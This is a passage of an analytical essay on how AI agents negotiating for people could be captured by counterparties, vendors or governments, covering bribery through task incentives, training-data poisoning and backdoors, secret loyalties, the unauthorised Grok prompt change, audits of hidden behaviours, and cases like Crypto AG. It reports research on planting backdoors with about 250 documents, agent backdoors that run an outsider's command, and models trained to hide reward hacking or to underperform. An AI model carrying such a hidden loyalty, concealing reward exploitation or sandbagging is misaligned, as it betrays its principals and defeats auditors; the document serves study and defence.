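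The agents in these games had no principal to betray. Their instructions were to survive and score points, and the tools helped them do both at the expense of rival players. A lawyer who cheats the other side for a client is dishonest but has not been captured. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though most models accepted them as often as before.

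This suggests that an effective bribe for software might be progress on its assigned task, since money is of no use to an agent. If a seller has told its delegate mainly to close a sale by Friday, a buyer could offer to sign quickly in exchange for a lower price. The delegate would be like Kosterina's diplomat, who gets credit only for deals the diplomat signs.

### A worse negotiator that nobody noticed

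A vendor could also tilt a deal by supplying a weaker model. Project Deal, the market in which AI agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings, gives an idea of how much that can cost. Anthropic did two runs with only its strongest model, Opus, and two that mixed Opus with the weaker Haiku.

In the mixed runs, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after setting a starting price of $60 and letting several buyers bid, while Haiku started at $40 and came down to $35. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Part of that gap may come from differences in what was sold.

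Users could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. That instruction had no clear effect on prices or sales once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave it.

The earlier finding that users of the weaker model did not notice needs some caution, because the sample was only 28 people. The 17-to-11 preference for Opus's results could easily be chance, but if two-thirds of all users preferred the better agent's results, a survey this small would miss it more often than not. The near-identical fairness ratings are stronger evidence, because participants could see all four sets of results when they answered, while an ordinary customer sees only one.

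A vendor could help a buyer without biasing the seller's agent, by running the buyer's agent on its best model and the seller's on a weaker one. The seller's agent would still do its best, and its transcript would contain nothing disloyal. Moving the seller to a weaker model would not prove bad faith either, because vendors have ordinary reasons, such as computing costs, to move customers between models.

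## What experiments show about influencing an AI model through its training

An instruction to favour a sponsor is visible to anyone who can read the system prompt that contains it. A preference learned in training is harder to find because it is encoded among billions of weights, and even the company running the application may not know about it. Training therefore appeals to outsiders who want lasting influence over a delegate, and some ways of influencing it don't require the vendor's agreement.

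### From a fixed cue to a general loyalty

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. It can produce a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. In principle it can also produce a secret loyalty, a planted disposition to advance one party's interests covertly across varied situations. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* places such behaviours along two dimensions: how widely they activate, and how freely the model chooses what to do. In the sale of the 14-million property, the scale might look like this:

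| | What sets it off | What the seller's model does |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A particular phrase in the buyer's message | Accepts the offer |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Any sign that the buyer is a certain company | Favours that company in whatever way suits the conversation |
| Broad secret loyalty | Nothing in particular | Looks for chances to help the company in every task, even when it isn't the buyer |

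Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, ranked general political bias as less sophisticated than backdoors because it shows up in ordinary answers and is fairly easy to detect. They thought the models they discussed could not yet scheme for someone across every situation, but that later models might.

A backdoor can stay hidden until a tester happens on the cue that triggers it. A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, while a backdoor may not. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that defenders can therefore start by listing the likely beneficiaries and testing for loyalty to each.

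### Six ways in

The traces in this table survive only if someone keeps the records:

| Entry point | Who the outsider has to pay or deceive | Whom it could reach | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Only the programs that collect and filter web pages | Users of every model trained on the pages | The pages, often in public archives |
| Licensed data | The company that sells the data, or someone on its staff | Users of every model whose developer bought it | A contract and the delivered files |
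| Labelling contractors | The people who grade a model's answers, or their employer | Users of that model | The grades, with a record of who gave them |
| Fine-tuning services | The firm that prepares the examples or runs the training | Users of the customised version | The examples and a log of the training run |
| System prompt | An employee who can edit it | Users of one application, from their next message | The change history |
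| Host's copy of the model | Staff who can replace files on the servers | Everyone the host serves, or one chosen customer | A file that doesn't match the developer's original |

Banerjee and Aarne consider the public web the easiest way for an outsider to get material into a model's training data, but they call this approach "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot control which pages a developer keeps. The later stages of training mostly use private data, so an outsider usually needs an insider's help to influence them. An insider can study the filters, and vendors may check the private data less carefully than text from the web.

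The earlier bribery arithmetic differs at each of these points. A vendor that would lose 5 billion if a side deal came to light has a strong reason to refuse one, but people can publish web pages without the vendor's permission. A contractor paid by the hour to grade answers probably has much less to lose than the engineer with 3 million at stake.

### What 250 documents did

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text to poison it. Because developers train models on so much text, this would require a huge number of pages and make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned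 documents into the training text.

The planted documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size tested, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

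Souly and colleagues also planted two other behaviours on a smaller scale. One model switched from English to German after a cue. The researchers fine-tuned other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service, to comply with harmful requests that the models would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, but the figure of 250 comes only from the gibberish experiment.

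Gibberish is no use to a counterparty, but the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. They left open whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor could survive later training. They planted it in three small models during the first stage of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an outsider's command on the user's machine when a cue appeared. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test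 requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller ones. Without the cue, the largest model almost never ran the command, and it performed about as well on ordinary tasks as a clean model.

In those tests, the cue was ordinary text that could come from the user's own request, such as a company's name in a file path. A rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to insert worked on only 10.5% of requests. This is worrying for negotiation, because the counterparty's name nearly always comes up and could serve as the cue.

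However, the 92.7% overstates how much a counterparty could rely on the backdoor. A behaviour that appears in 8% of attempts will appear at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93% of the time, and most negotiations happen only once. Hu and colleagues' main experiment also used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained, though some effect remained when they cut their amount to a two-hundredth.

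Labelling contractors, who compare a model's answers and mark the better one, are another possible route. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes an experiment in which about 5% of the labels had to be wrong to plant a general-purpose backdoor. With a different training method, 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour. In a set of a million comparisons, that would be 50,000 and 5,000 wrong labels. One large contractor could supply that many, but a single dishonest worker probably could not.

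### From gibberish to a lower price

Researchers have shown that outsiders can plant simple behaviours in a model with little data, and that some of these behaviours survive later training. No published experiment appears to have planted a bias in a negotiating model, and no counterparty is known to have bought such a bias through a model's training. The claim that a buyer could use the same methods to lower a property price by a million is still an extrapolation.

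The closest experiment comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The researchers fine-tuned one model to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. They fine-tuned another to subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A model that can learn to flatter one company's staff could presumably learn to concede to them too. But the researchers controlled the fine-tuning, whereas someone who tries to influence a model by publishing web pages can't control which pages end up in its training data.

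Planting a bias toward one party is also harder than making a model produce gibberish, because the model has to concede slightly more than it should to that party while its messages still sound sensible. An outsider who poisoned public text could not check the result until the developer released the model, perhaps a year later, when the negotiation might already be over.

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that people motivated by money would try to influence a model through its training. Ransomware and theft pay better, and Banerjee and Aarne judged a scheme to make models recommend certain shares too unpredictable, since nobody knows how closely investors follow such advice. This argument is weaker for an AI delegate with authority to sign a deal. If the seller's delegate accepts 13 million instead of 14 million, the buyer saves 1 million without having to influence anyone else.

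### Propaganda written for models to absorb

Propagandists already appear to be trying to reach models through the web. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Researchers believe its main audience is AI models.

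DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. To see whether propaganda reached a finished model, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the first sentence of an article and checked whether it could complete the rest:

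- **An article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster:** the model reproduced it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.
- **Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign:** the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from its "Reliable Russian News" site, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages.
- **Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms:** the model reproduced none of the articles, because the design of the sites left the archive with empty pages.
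- **Paid press releases on the Glassbridge sites:** the model reproduced one almost word for word, and recalled companies' phone numbers and web addresses from others.

The press releases are the most relevant to commercial side deals, since a company can pay for one. But a model that can reproduce a press release won't necessarily give worse advice because of it. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so DFRLab could not test the Pravda network's effect. DFRLab's prediction that the material will almost certainly skew future answers goes beyond its evidence.

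Tests of chatbots have produced very different results. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a later academic study that put 13 questions to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference.

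A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat a site's claims without having been trained on them. The vendor can stop this by blocking the site, but material already in the model's weights is much harder to remove.

One person seems to have influenced a commercial model through its training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. In 2025, this text let users get around the model's safety rules.

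### The unauthorised change to Grok

Someone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt can change its behavior without touching the training data. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a dog show photo and asked whether it was true, Grok again brought up "white genocide", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

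xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the company's review process. The company did not name the person responsible or explain the motive, and there is no public evidence that anyone paid for the change. xAI had also blamed an employee three months earlier, when Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

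People noticed the May change within a day because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had caused the response to appear far more often than they intended. An instruction to accept slightly lower offers from one buyer would be harder to notice because it would not show up in unrelated conversations, such as one about baseball.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. Publication helps only if it is complete. When Grok produced antisemitic replies that July, xAI partly blamed a line in the prompt that, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed, did not appear in the published history.

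Also in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was an unintended result of the model having information about who made it. If so, a model can favour its makers without anyone intending it to, and an auditor who finds favouritism still has to establish whether it was deliberate.

Other vendors disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic published prompts for its own apps, but these do not apply to products that other companies build on its models, and most negotiating agents may be such products.

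### Searching a finished model for hidden aims

In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who had not been told about this aim then investigated the model. Three of them discovered the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

Exercises with human teams are slow and can't be repeated with people who already know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI model as the investigator. Each of its 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. The investigator questions a target, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this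 to 58%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that examined a model's internal workings helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best questioning methods.

An auditor might identify a favoured party by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but when the investigator used this method, the imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

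These success rates would be lower in practice. The investigator knew that every model had something to find, and a run could count as successful even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. The same audit of a model with nothing to find would also produce ten suspicions. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another exercise in which questioning from outside was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A captured delegate that bargained a little less hard could be difficult to catch for the same reason.

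Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model from outside rarely reveals a planted loyalty. Checking the training data did reveal it. When another model rated small samples of the data for suspicious content, between a third and 71% of the items with the highest rating were poisoned, though each figure is based on only three to seven items.

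### Checking the data and the files

Training data is easiest to inspect when there isn't much of it. A property company that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 past sales can read a good part of the file. A developer that collects trillions of words has to rely on automatic filters, and even very good ones may let too much through. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an outsider would have to publish 250,000 for 250 to get through, which is about as many articles as the Pravda network publishes in a month.

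The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models, which no public experiment has tested. A stricter filter also removes more harmless text, which can make the model worse. Some poisoned examples look innocent even to a checker who knows what to look for, so Banerjee and Aarne treat filtering as only one of several defences.

They also want developers to keep provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and what anyone did to it afterwards. For data from outside suppliers, they suggest an auditable chain of custody, like the one police keep for evidence. These records could lead an investigator from a suspicious behaviour to the batch of examples behind it and then to the person who supplied them, though they would not stop a bribed contractor. Most web pages have no such trail beyond an address and a date.

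To protect the finished model, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release and that someone regularly check the host's copy against a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one weight changes. A host that secretly swapped in another model, whether for money or on a government's orders, would fail the check unless it could fake the result.

A matching hash shows only that the host is running the version the developer approved. It does not cover the system prompt or show that the developer trained the model honestly. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about senior executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An executive who got an altered model approved would also have changed the reference hash, so every copy would pass.

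## Documented cases of governments using technology suppliers against their users

Unlike an ordinary counterparty, a vendor's home government can order the vendor to hand over data, refuse it a licence, or secretly buy the company. A government seeking an advantage in a negotiation could use a supplier to read a delegate's messages, weaken the tools that protect those messages, cut off the delegate's service, or bias the supplier's advice.

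Only tilted advice amounts to capture, because it means the delegate is serving someone else. But a loyal delegate is not much help if it stops working the day before a deadline or if the other side has read its instructions.

| What the government does | Effect on the negotiation | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads messages | The other side learns the principal's fallback terms | Strong: Washington naval conference, 1921–22 |
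| Weakens tools | Messages the principal thinks are secret become readable | Strong: Crypto AG, from 1970 |
| Cuts off service | The principal loses the service, or concedes something to keep it | Strong for satellite images in 2025 and two AI models in 2026, disputed for Starlink |
| Tilts advice | The principal accepts worse terms and thinks them good | No known case in a negotiation |

### Japan's instructions at the Washington naval conference

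In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to limit their navies. They bargained over the ratio between their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers. The Americans and the British wanted 5-5-3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, while the Japanese wanted 5-5-3.5. For every 100,000 tons of American warships, Japan would have 60,000 tons under the first ratio and 70,000 under the second. Naval officers on both sides thought the difference could decide whether Japan was able to hold off the American fleet in a war.

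An American codebreaking bureau led by Herbert Yardley was reading Japan's telegrams. The State Department and the Army jointly funded the bureau, and it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the US Army. Some included the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept, 5-5-3.

Because the Americans had learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept, they could keep refusing 3.5 without weighing each refusal against the risk that Japan would go home. They only had to wait for the Japanese delegates to use the permission they already had, and Japan accepted 5-5-3.

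The Americans had this advantage partly because of where the cables ran. Tokyo's instructions to its delegation travelled over Pacific and transcontinental lines, where the United States could intercept them. The US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* explains that Britain had better codebreakers, who could also read Japan's main codes, but they saw only the telegrams that Tokyo and Washington forwarded to embassies in London and Europe, which did not include the key instructions. The American delegates were at home, so they had little need to send telegrams.

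The cable companies may have helped. Earlier in his career, Yardley had persuaded telegraph operators in Washington to steal coded diplomatic messages for him to practise on, according to another history published by the US Department of Defense. An engineer at a cloud host today could copy a customer's messages for a friend in much the same way.

### How much the telegrams were worth

The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, says the United States "out-negotiated the Japanese" because of Yardley's work. The Department of Defense history is more cautious, because Britain and the United States both insisted on the 5-5-3 ratio and were in a strong position, so they might have got it anyway. The New York Times had even guessed Japan's limit without reading any telegrams.

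Japan didn't do badly out of the treaty either. It was the weakest of the three main naval powers and would have fallen much further behind in an unrestricted arms race. It also scrapped far fewer ships than the other two. The United States then failed to build all the ships it was allowed, and the actual ratio between the American and Japanese fleets fell from 5-3 to almost 4-3. The United States gained at most half a point in the ratio from the telegrams, and may have gained nothing.

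At the 1927 Geneva conference, Britain could read both American and Japanese communications, but the talks still collapsed because the three governments' positions were irreconcilable. Knowing the least the other side will accept cannot produce a deal if no terms are acceptable to everyone.

At the 1930 conference in London, British codebreakers seem to have read the messages of the American, French, Italian and Japanese delegations. The US Navy's codebreakers had warned that American codes would become "hopelessly compromised" and offered a more secure system as a fallback, but nobody took up the offer. Even so, codebreaking was only Britain's second-best source, after ordinary conversations with the other delegates. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had accepted many American demands before the conference because he wanted American support for wider disarmament.

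Instructions to an AI delegate hosted on a vendor's servers can be easier to read than a coded telegram, because the servers normally process them unencrypted. A trade ministry that tells the delegate the highest tariff it would accept has also given that figure to the vendor, and to any government that can make the vendor hand it over.

### The cipher-machine company that two intelligence services owned

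Governments that encrypt their messages have to trust whoever supplies the encryption. For decades, many bought machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. According to the Crypto Museum, each held half the shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA was the sole owner from 30 June 1994.

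The owners helped run the company. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, the CIA and the NSA, with their German partners, took part in hiring decisions, designed the technology, sabotaged the encryption algorithms and chose which countries to sell to. A customer's machine encrypted messages as expected, but the NSA could read them.

Crypto's customers paid for the operation. The company's annual sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and it grew to over 250 employees, according to the CIA's internal history, as quoted in The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*. By the early 1980s, Crypto's machines provided more than half of the intelligence gathered by the NSA group that covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia.

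The customers included Egypt, Iran, Argentina and other Latin American governments. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, lists several occasions when the access proved useful:

- **Camp David, 1978:** the NSA read Egyptian messages while President Jimmy Carter was hosting peace talks between Egypt and Israel.
- **The Tehran hostage crisis, from 1979:** it monitored Iran's leaders while they held American embassy staff.
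- **The Iran–Iraq War:** it read more than 19,000 encrypted messages.
- **The Falklands War, 1982:** the United States passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain.

Camp David is the closest of these cases to a normal negotiation. The Americans read President Anwar Sadat's messages to and from Cairo during the talks. The intelligence historian Richard Aldrich told Swissinfo that Carter was playing poker "but could see all the cards". That is a slight overstatement, since Egypt's messages would not have revealed Israel's whole position. Carter was also mediating and wanted both sides to sign. He could have used Egypt's private limits to push Sadat towards them, or to find terms both countries could accept, so the intercepts alone do not establish that Egypt got a worse deal.

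The evidence for the operation itself is very good. German, American and Swiss journalists revealed it in February 2020, using the CIA's own history of it. The CIA had a motive to exaggerate its success, and the history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", but the agency had little reason to invent the ownership or the sabotage.

Crypto AG also shows that a company's side deal can stay secret for a long time, in this case officially for about 50 years. Most of the 250 employees could presumably do their jobs without knowing who owned the company. Vendors are usually deterred by the fear of losing their customers, but that deterrent is much weaker when the owner bought the company to spy on them.

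### The reported threat to Ukraine's Starlink service

A government can also use a supplier against its users by cutting off their access. Early in 2025, the Trump administration pressed Ukraine for a share of its critical minerals, such as lithium and titanium, as repayment for wartime aid. One proposal would have given Washington and American companies 50% of these minerals. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy refused, saying the United States had offered no specific security guarantees in return.

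Ukraine's army depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for communications and for flying drones. Citing three unnamed sources, Shalal and Roulette reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-US could cut Ukraine’s access to Starlink internet services over minerals* that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access. One source, who had been briefed on the talks, went further and said the Americans told Ukraine that it faced an imminent shutdown unless it reached a minerals deal.

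Musk called the report false but offered no evidence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*. Zelenskyy also denied it, saying at a press conference on 23 February that there had been "no hints" of a shutdown and that Starlink was a paid service (Tyshchenko and Kutielieva, 2025). He added that Ukraine should still prepare for a shutdown.

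Both men had reasons to deny the threat even if it was real. Musk was selling Starlink to other governments, and Zelenskyy needed to stay on good terms with Washington. But the sources were anonymous, and only one of them described an explicit threat, so it remains unproven.

Even an unproven threat can affect a negotiation if the other side believes it. Ukraine's defence minister said within days that the country was working on alternatives to Starlink. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that by early March the European satellite company Eutelsat was discussing with the EU how it might serve Ukraine. Eutelsat claimed to match Starlink's coverage in Europe, but its low-orbit network had about 600 satellites, compared with Starlink's 7,000.

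A supplier's owner can also refuse service. Zelenskyy later said that Musk had rejected a plan to use Starlink for strikes deep inside Russia because Musk considered it a dangerous escalation, according to PBS's *Zelenskyy details rift with Ukraine’s dismissed defense minister Fedorov*. Zelenskyy said he had already told Trump that Musk had agreed.

### The satellite images that did stop

Two weeks after the Starlink report, the United States did cut off Ukraine's access to another service, commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025) reports that an American agency confirmed on 7 March 2025 that it had "temporarily suspended" access. Ukrainian users began to regain access on 12 March, the day after talks between the two countries ended a wider suspension of American military aid.

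Officials confirmed the suspension, and it ended as soon as the talks succeeded, so it is better evidence than the Starlink report that a government will withdraw a technology service during a negotiation. But it was part of a broader cut in aid, and nobody can separate its effect on Ukraine's position from the effect of losing weapons and intelligence.

Maxar, which supplied many of the images, insisted that it had not let any customer down. Its *Statement* (2025) explained that Ukraine was not a direct customer and that any disruption resulted from another customer's decision. This was true but did not help Ukraine. Someone who uses an AI delegate through another company's app is in a similar position, because the model developer's contract is with the app maker. If the app maker loses access or changes its policy, the user may have no claim against the developer.

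### The order that switched off two AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

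The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the directive. The government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting past the model's safety restrictions. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated it, that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

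In both accounts, the government's stated concern was hacking, and there is no evidence that it wanted leverage over a particular user. But under the order, any principal whose delegate ran on Fable 5 would still have lost that delegate without warning that Friday evening, even in the middle of a negotiation.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, according to MeriTalk. For a few days, some American organisations could use one of the world's most capable models while foreign ones could not. A government could exploit such a gap if it and its counterparty relied on the same vendor. As in Project Deal, the party with the weaker model might not notice that it got worse terms.

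When the controls ended, Anthropic said it would give federal authorities new models to test before release, and it assigned research teams to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only protection against hackers, but a foreign ministry about to negotiate with the United States might still want to know exactly what he meant.

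The order also seems to have influenced Anthropic's main competitor. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a general release in July. Adam Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, that companies now need permission in practice to release a powerful model, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The think tank is left-leaning and often criticizes President Trump, but OpenAI's own announcement supports the point about GPT-5.6. In October, the government had still not published its "voluntary framework" for new models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that even the list of models it covers was unclear.

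### What American export law allows

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Export rules allow the department to send such letters without consulting the public first. It had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

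Lawyers doubt that the rules stretch that far. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to think that a chatbot's reply is not a release:

1. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code.
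2. In 2016 the department itself explained that potential access to a technology does not amount to a release.
3. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
4. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The government has a reasonable answer to the first of these. A competitor can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies, which transfers some of the technology without anyone seeing the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, a cyberattack tool. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason to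 ban every foreigner from asking harmless questions.

In the letter, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it presumably would not have done if existing law clearly covered remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

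The order's uncertain legal basis did not protect users in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed it the same evening despite disagreeing with it. A vendor that breaks export law risks severe penalties, and a court case can easily take longer than a negotiation.

Export law lets a government withhold a model from foreigners but gives it no obvious power to control the advice they get from it. A government that wanted to influence that advice would have to use its power over licences as an informal threat.

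### Laws that reach a user's messages

Other laws are better suited to reading users' messages. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress renews for a few years at a time, lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures but not individual targets. Companies can challenge an order in that court, but the foreign user normally won't know the order exists.

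In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to stay able to provide data when officials present a warrant. This can include being able to remove encryption the company itself applied. The minister must consider whether the demand is proportionate and feasible, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. The company generally may not tell its users about the notice.

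China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. It also requires the intelligence services to respect people's lawful rights, but the duty to help is worded so broadly that it could cover altering a product as well as handing over data. Such a law establishes what a government could demand of a vendor, but it isn't evidence that the government has made the demand.

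### Why tilted advice has the thinnest record

Governments influence the output of AI models. China openly requires chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and its developers train their models to comply. But a model that avoids criticising the Communist Party will not necessarily concede too much in a contract with a Chinese company. Testing this would require running the same negotiation with Chinese and non-Chinese counterparties.

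Conner finds it "easy to imagine" the US administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. He is warning of a possible abuse of power and gives no example of such a demand.

Cases may be lacking because tilting is the hardest of the four methods to detect. Crypto AG's customers would have found no sign of sabotage in their own telegrams, and a model's weights are harder to examine than a cipher machine. Another possible explanation is that governments rarely need to tilt advice. If officials can read a foreign delegate's instructions, they know the worst terms the delegate will accept and can hold out for them, as the Americans did in 1921. Reading the instructions requires no change to the model, so an auditor testing it for bias would find nothing wrong.

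### What it costs the home state

A government needs little effort or money to use a supplier it controls. The Commerce Department needed one letter to switch off two models available to hundreds of millions of people, and the CIA and the BND each paid less than $3 million for Crypto AG.

The larger harm comes later, when foreign customers stop trusting the country's companies. CEPA, a research group on US-European relations, wrote that the Anthropic order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors made gains. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

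This cost discourages some methods much more than others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that foreign customers would cancel 10 billion in business if they learned that a government had used a vendor against them. Cutting off a service costs the full 10 billion because customers notice at once, but reading their messages costs that much only if someone finds out. If the chance of exposure is 2% a year, the expected cost is 200 million in the first year, and the operation has a 36% chance of staying secret for 50 years, about as long as Crypto AG's did. The companies would also bear most of the loss, while the intelligence service would get most of the benefit.

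So commercial self-interest probably gives users some protection against sudden shutdowns, but much less against having their communications read. It also protects ordinary users better than important ones. An intelligence service is unlikely to risk a national industry over the sale of a 14-million property, but it might do so over a trade agreement or a peace treaty, where the other party may be the vendor's own government.

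A government with enough computers and engineers can avoid relying on a foreign vendor by running its own model, perhaps an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download. The developer's home state then cannot read the government's messages through the vendor or switch the model off. But a preference planted in the weights would come with the download, and many governments lack the means to run a model as good as the vendor's.

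## Whether using several AI vendors makes capture harder

A principal that cannot run a good model of its own could hire several vendors and accept a deal only when their delegates agree. The counterparty would then have to win over more than one company. The protection this gives depends on whether the vendors are really separate and how the principal combines their answers.

### How few companies there are to choose from

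The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Only eight offered the best quality available at some price point, and nearly all leading models came from the United States or China. The brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic", although a developer usually stays among the leaders for only a few months.

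Hosting is more concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). In the third quarter of 2023 their share was 61%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). (The OECD cites 74% for 2023 from another source, so the exact share depends on what one counts as cloud.)

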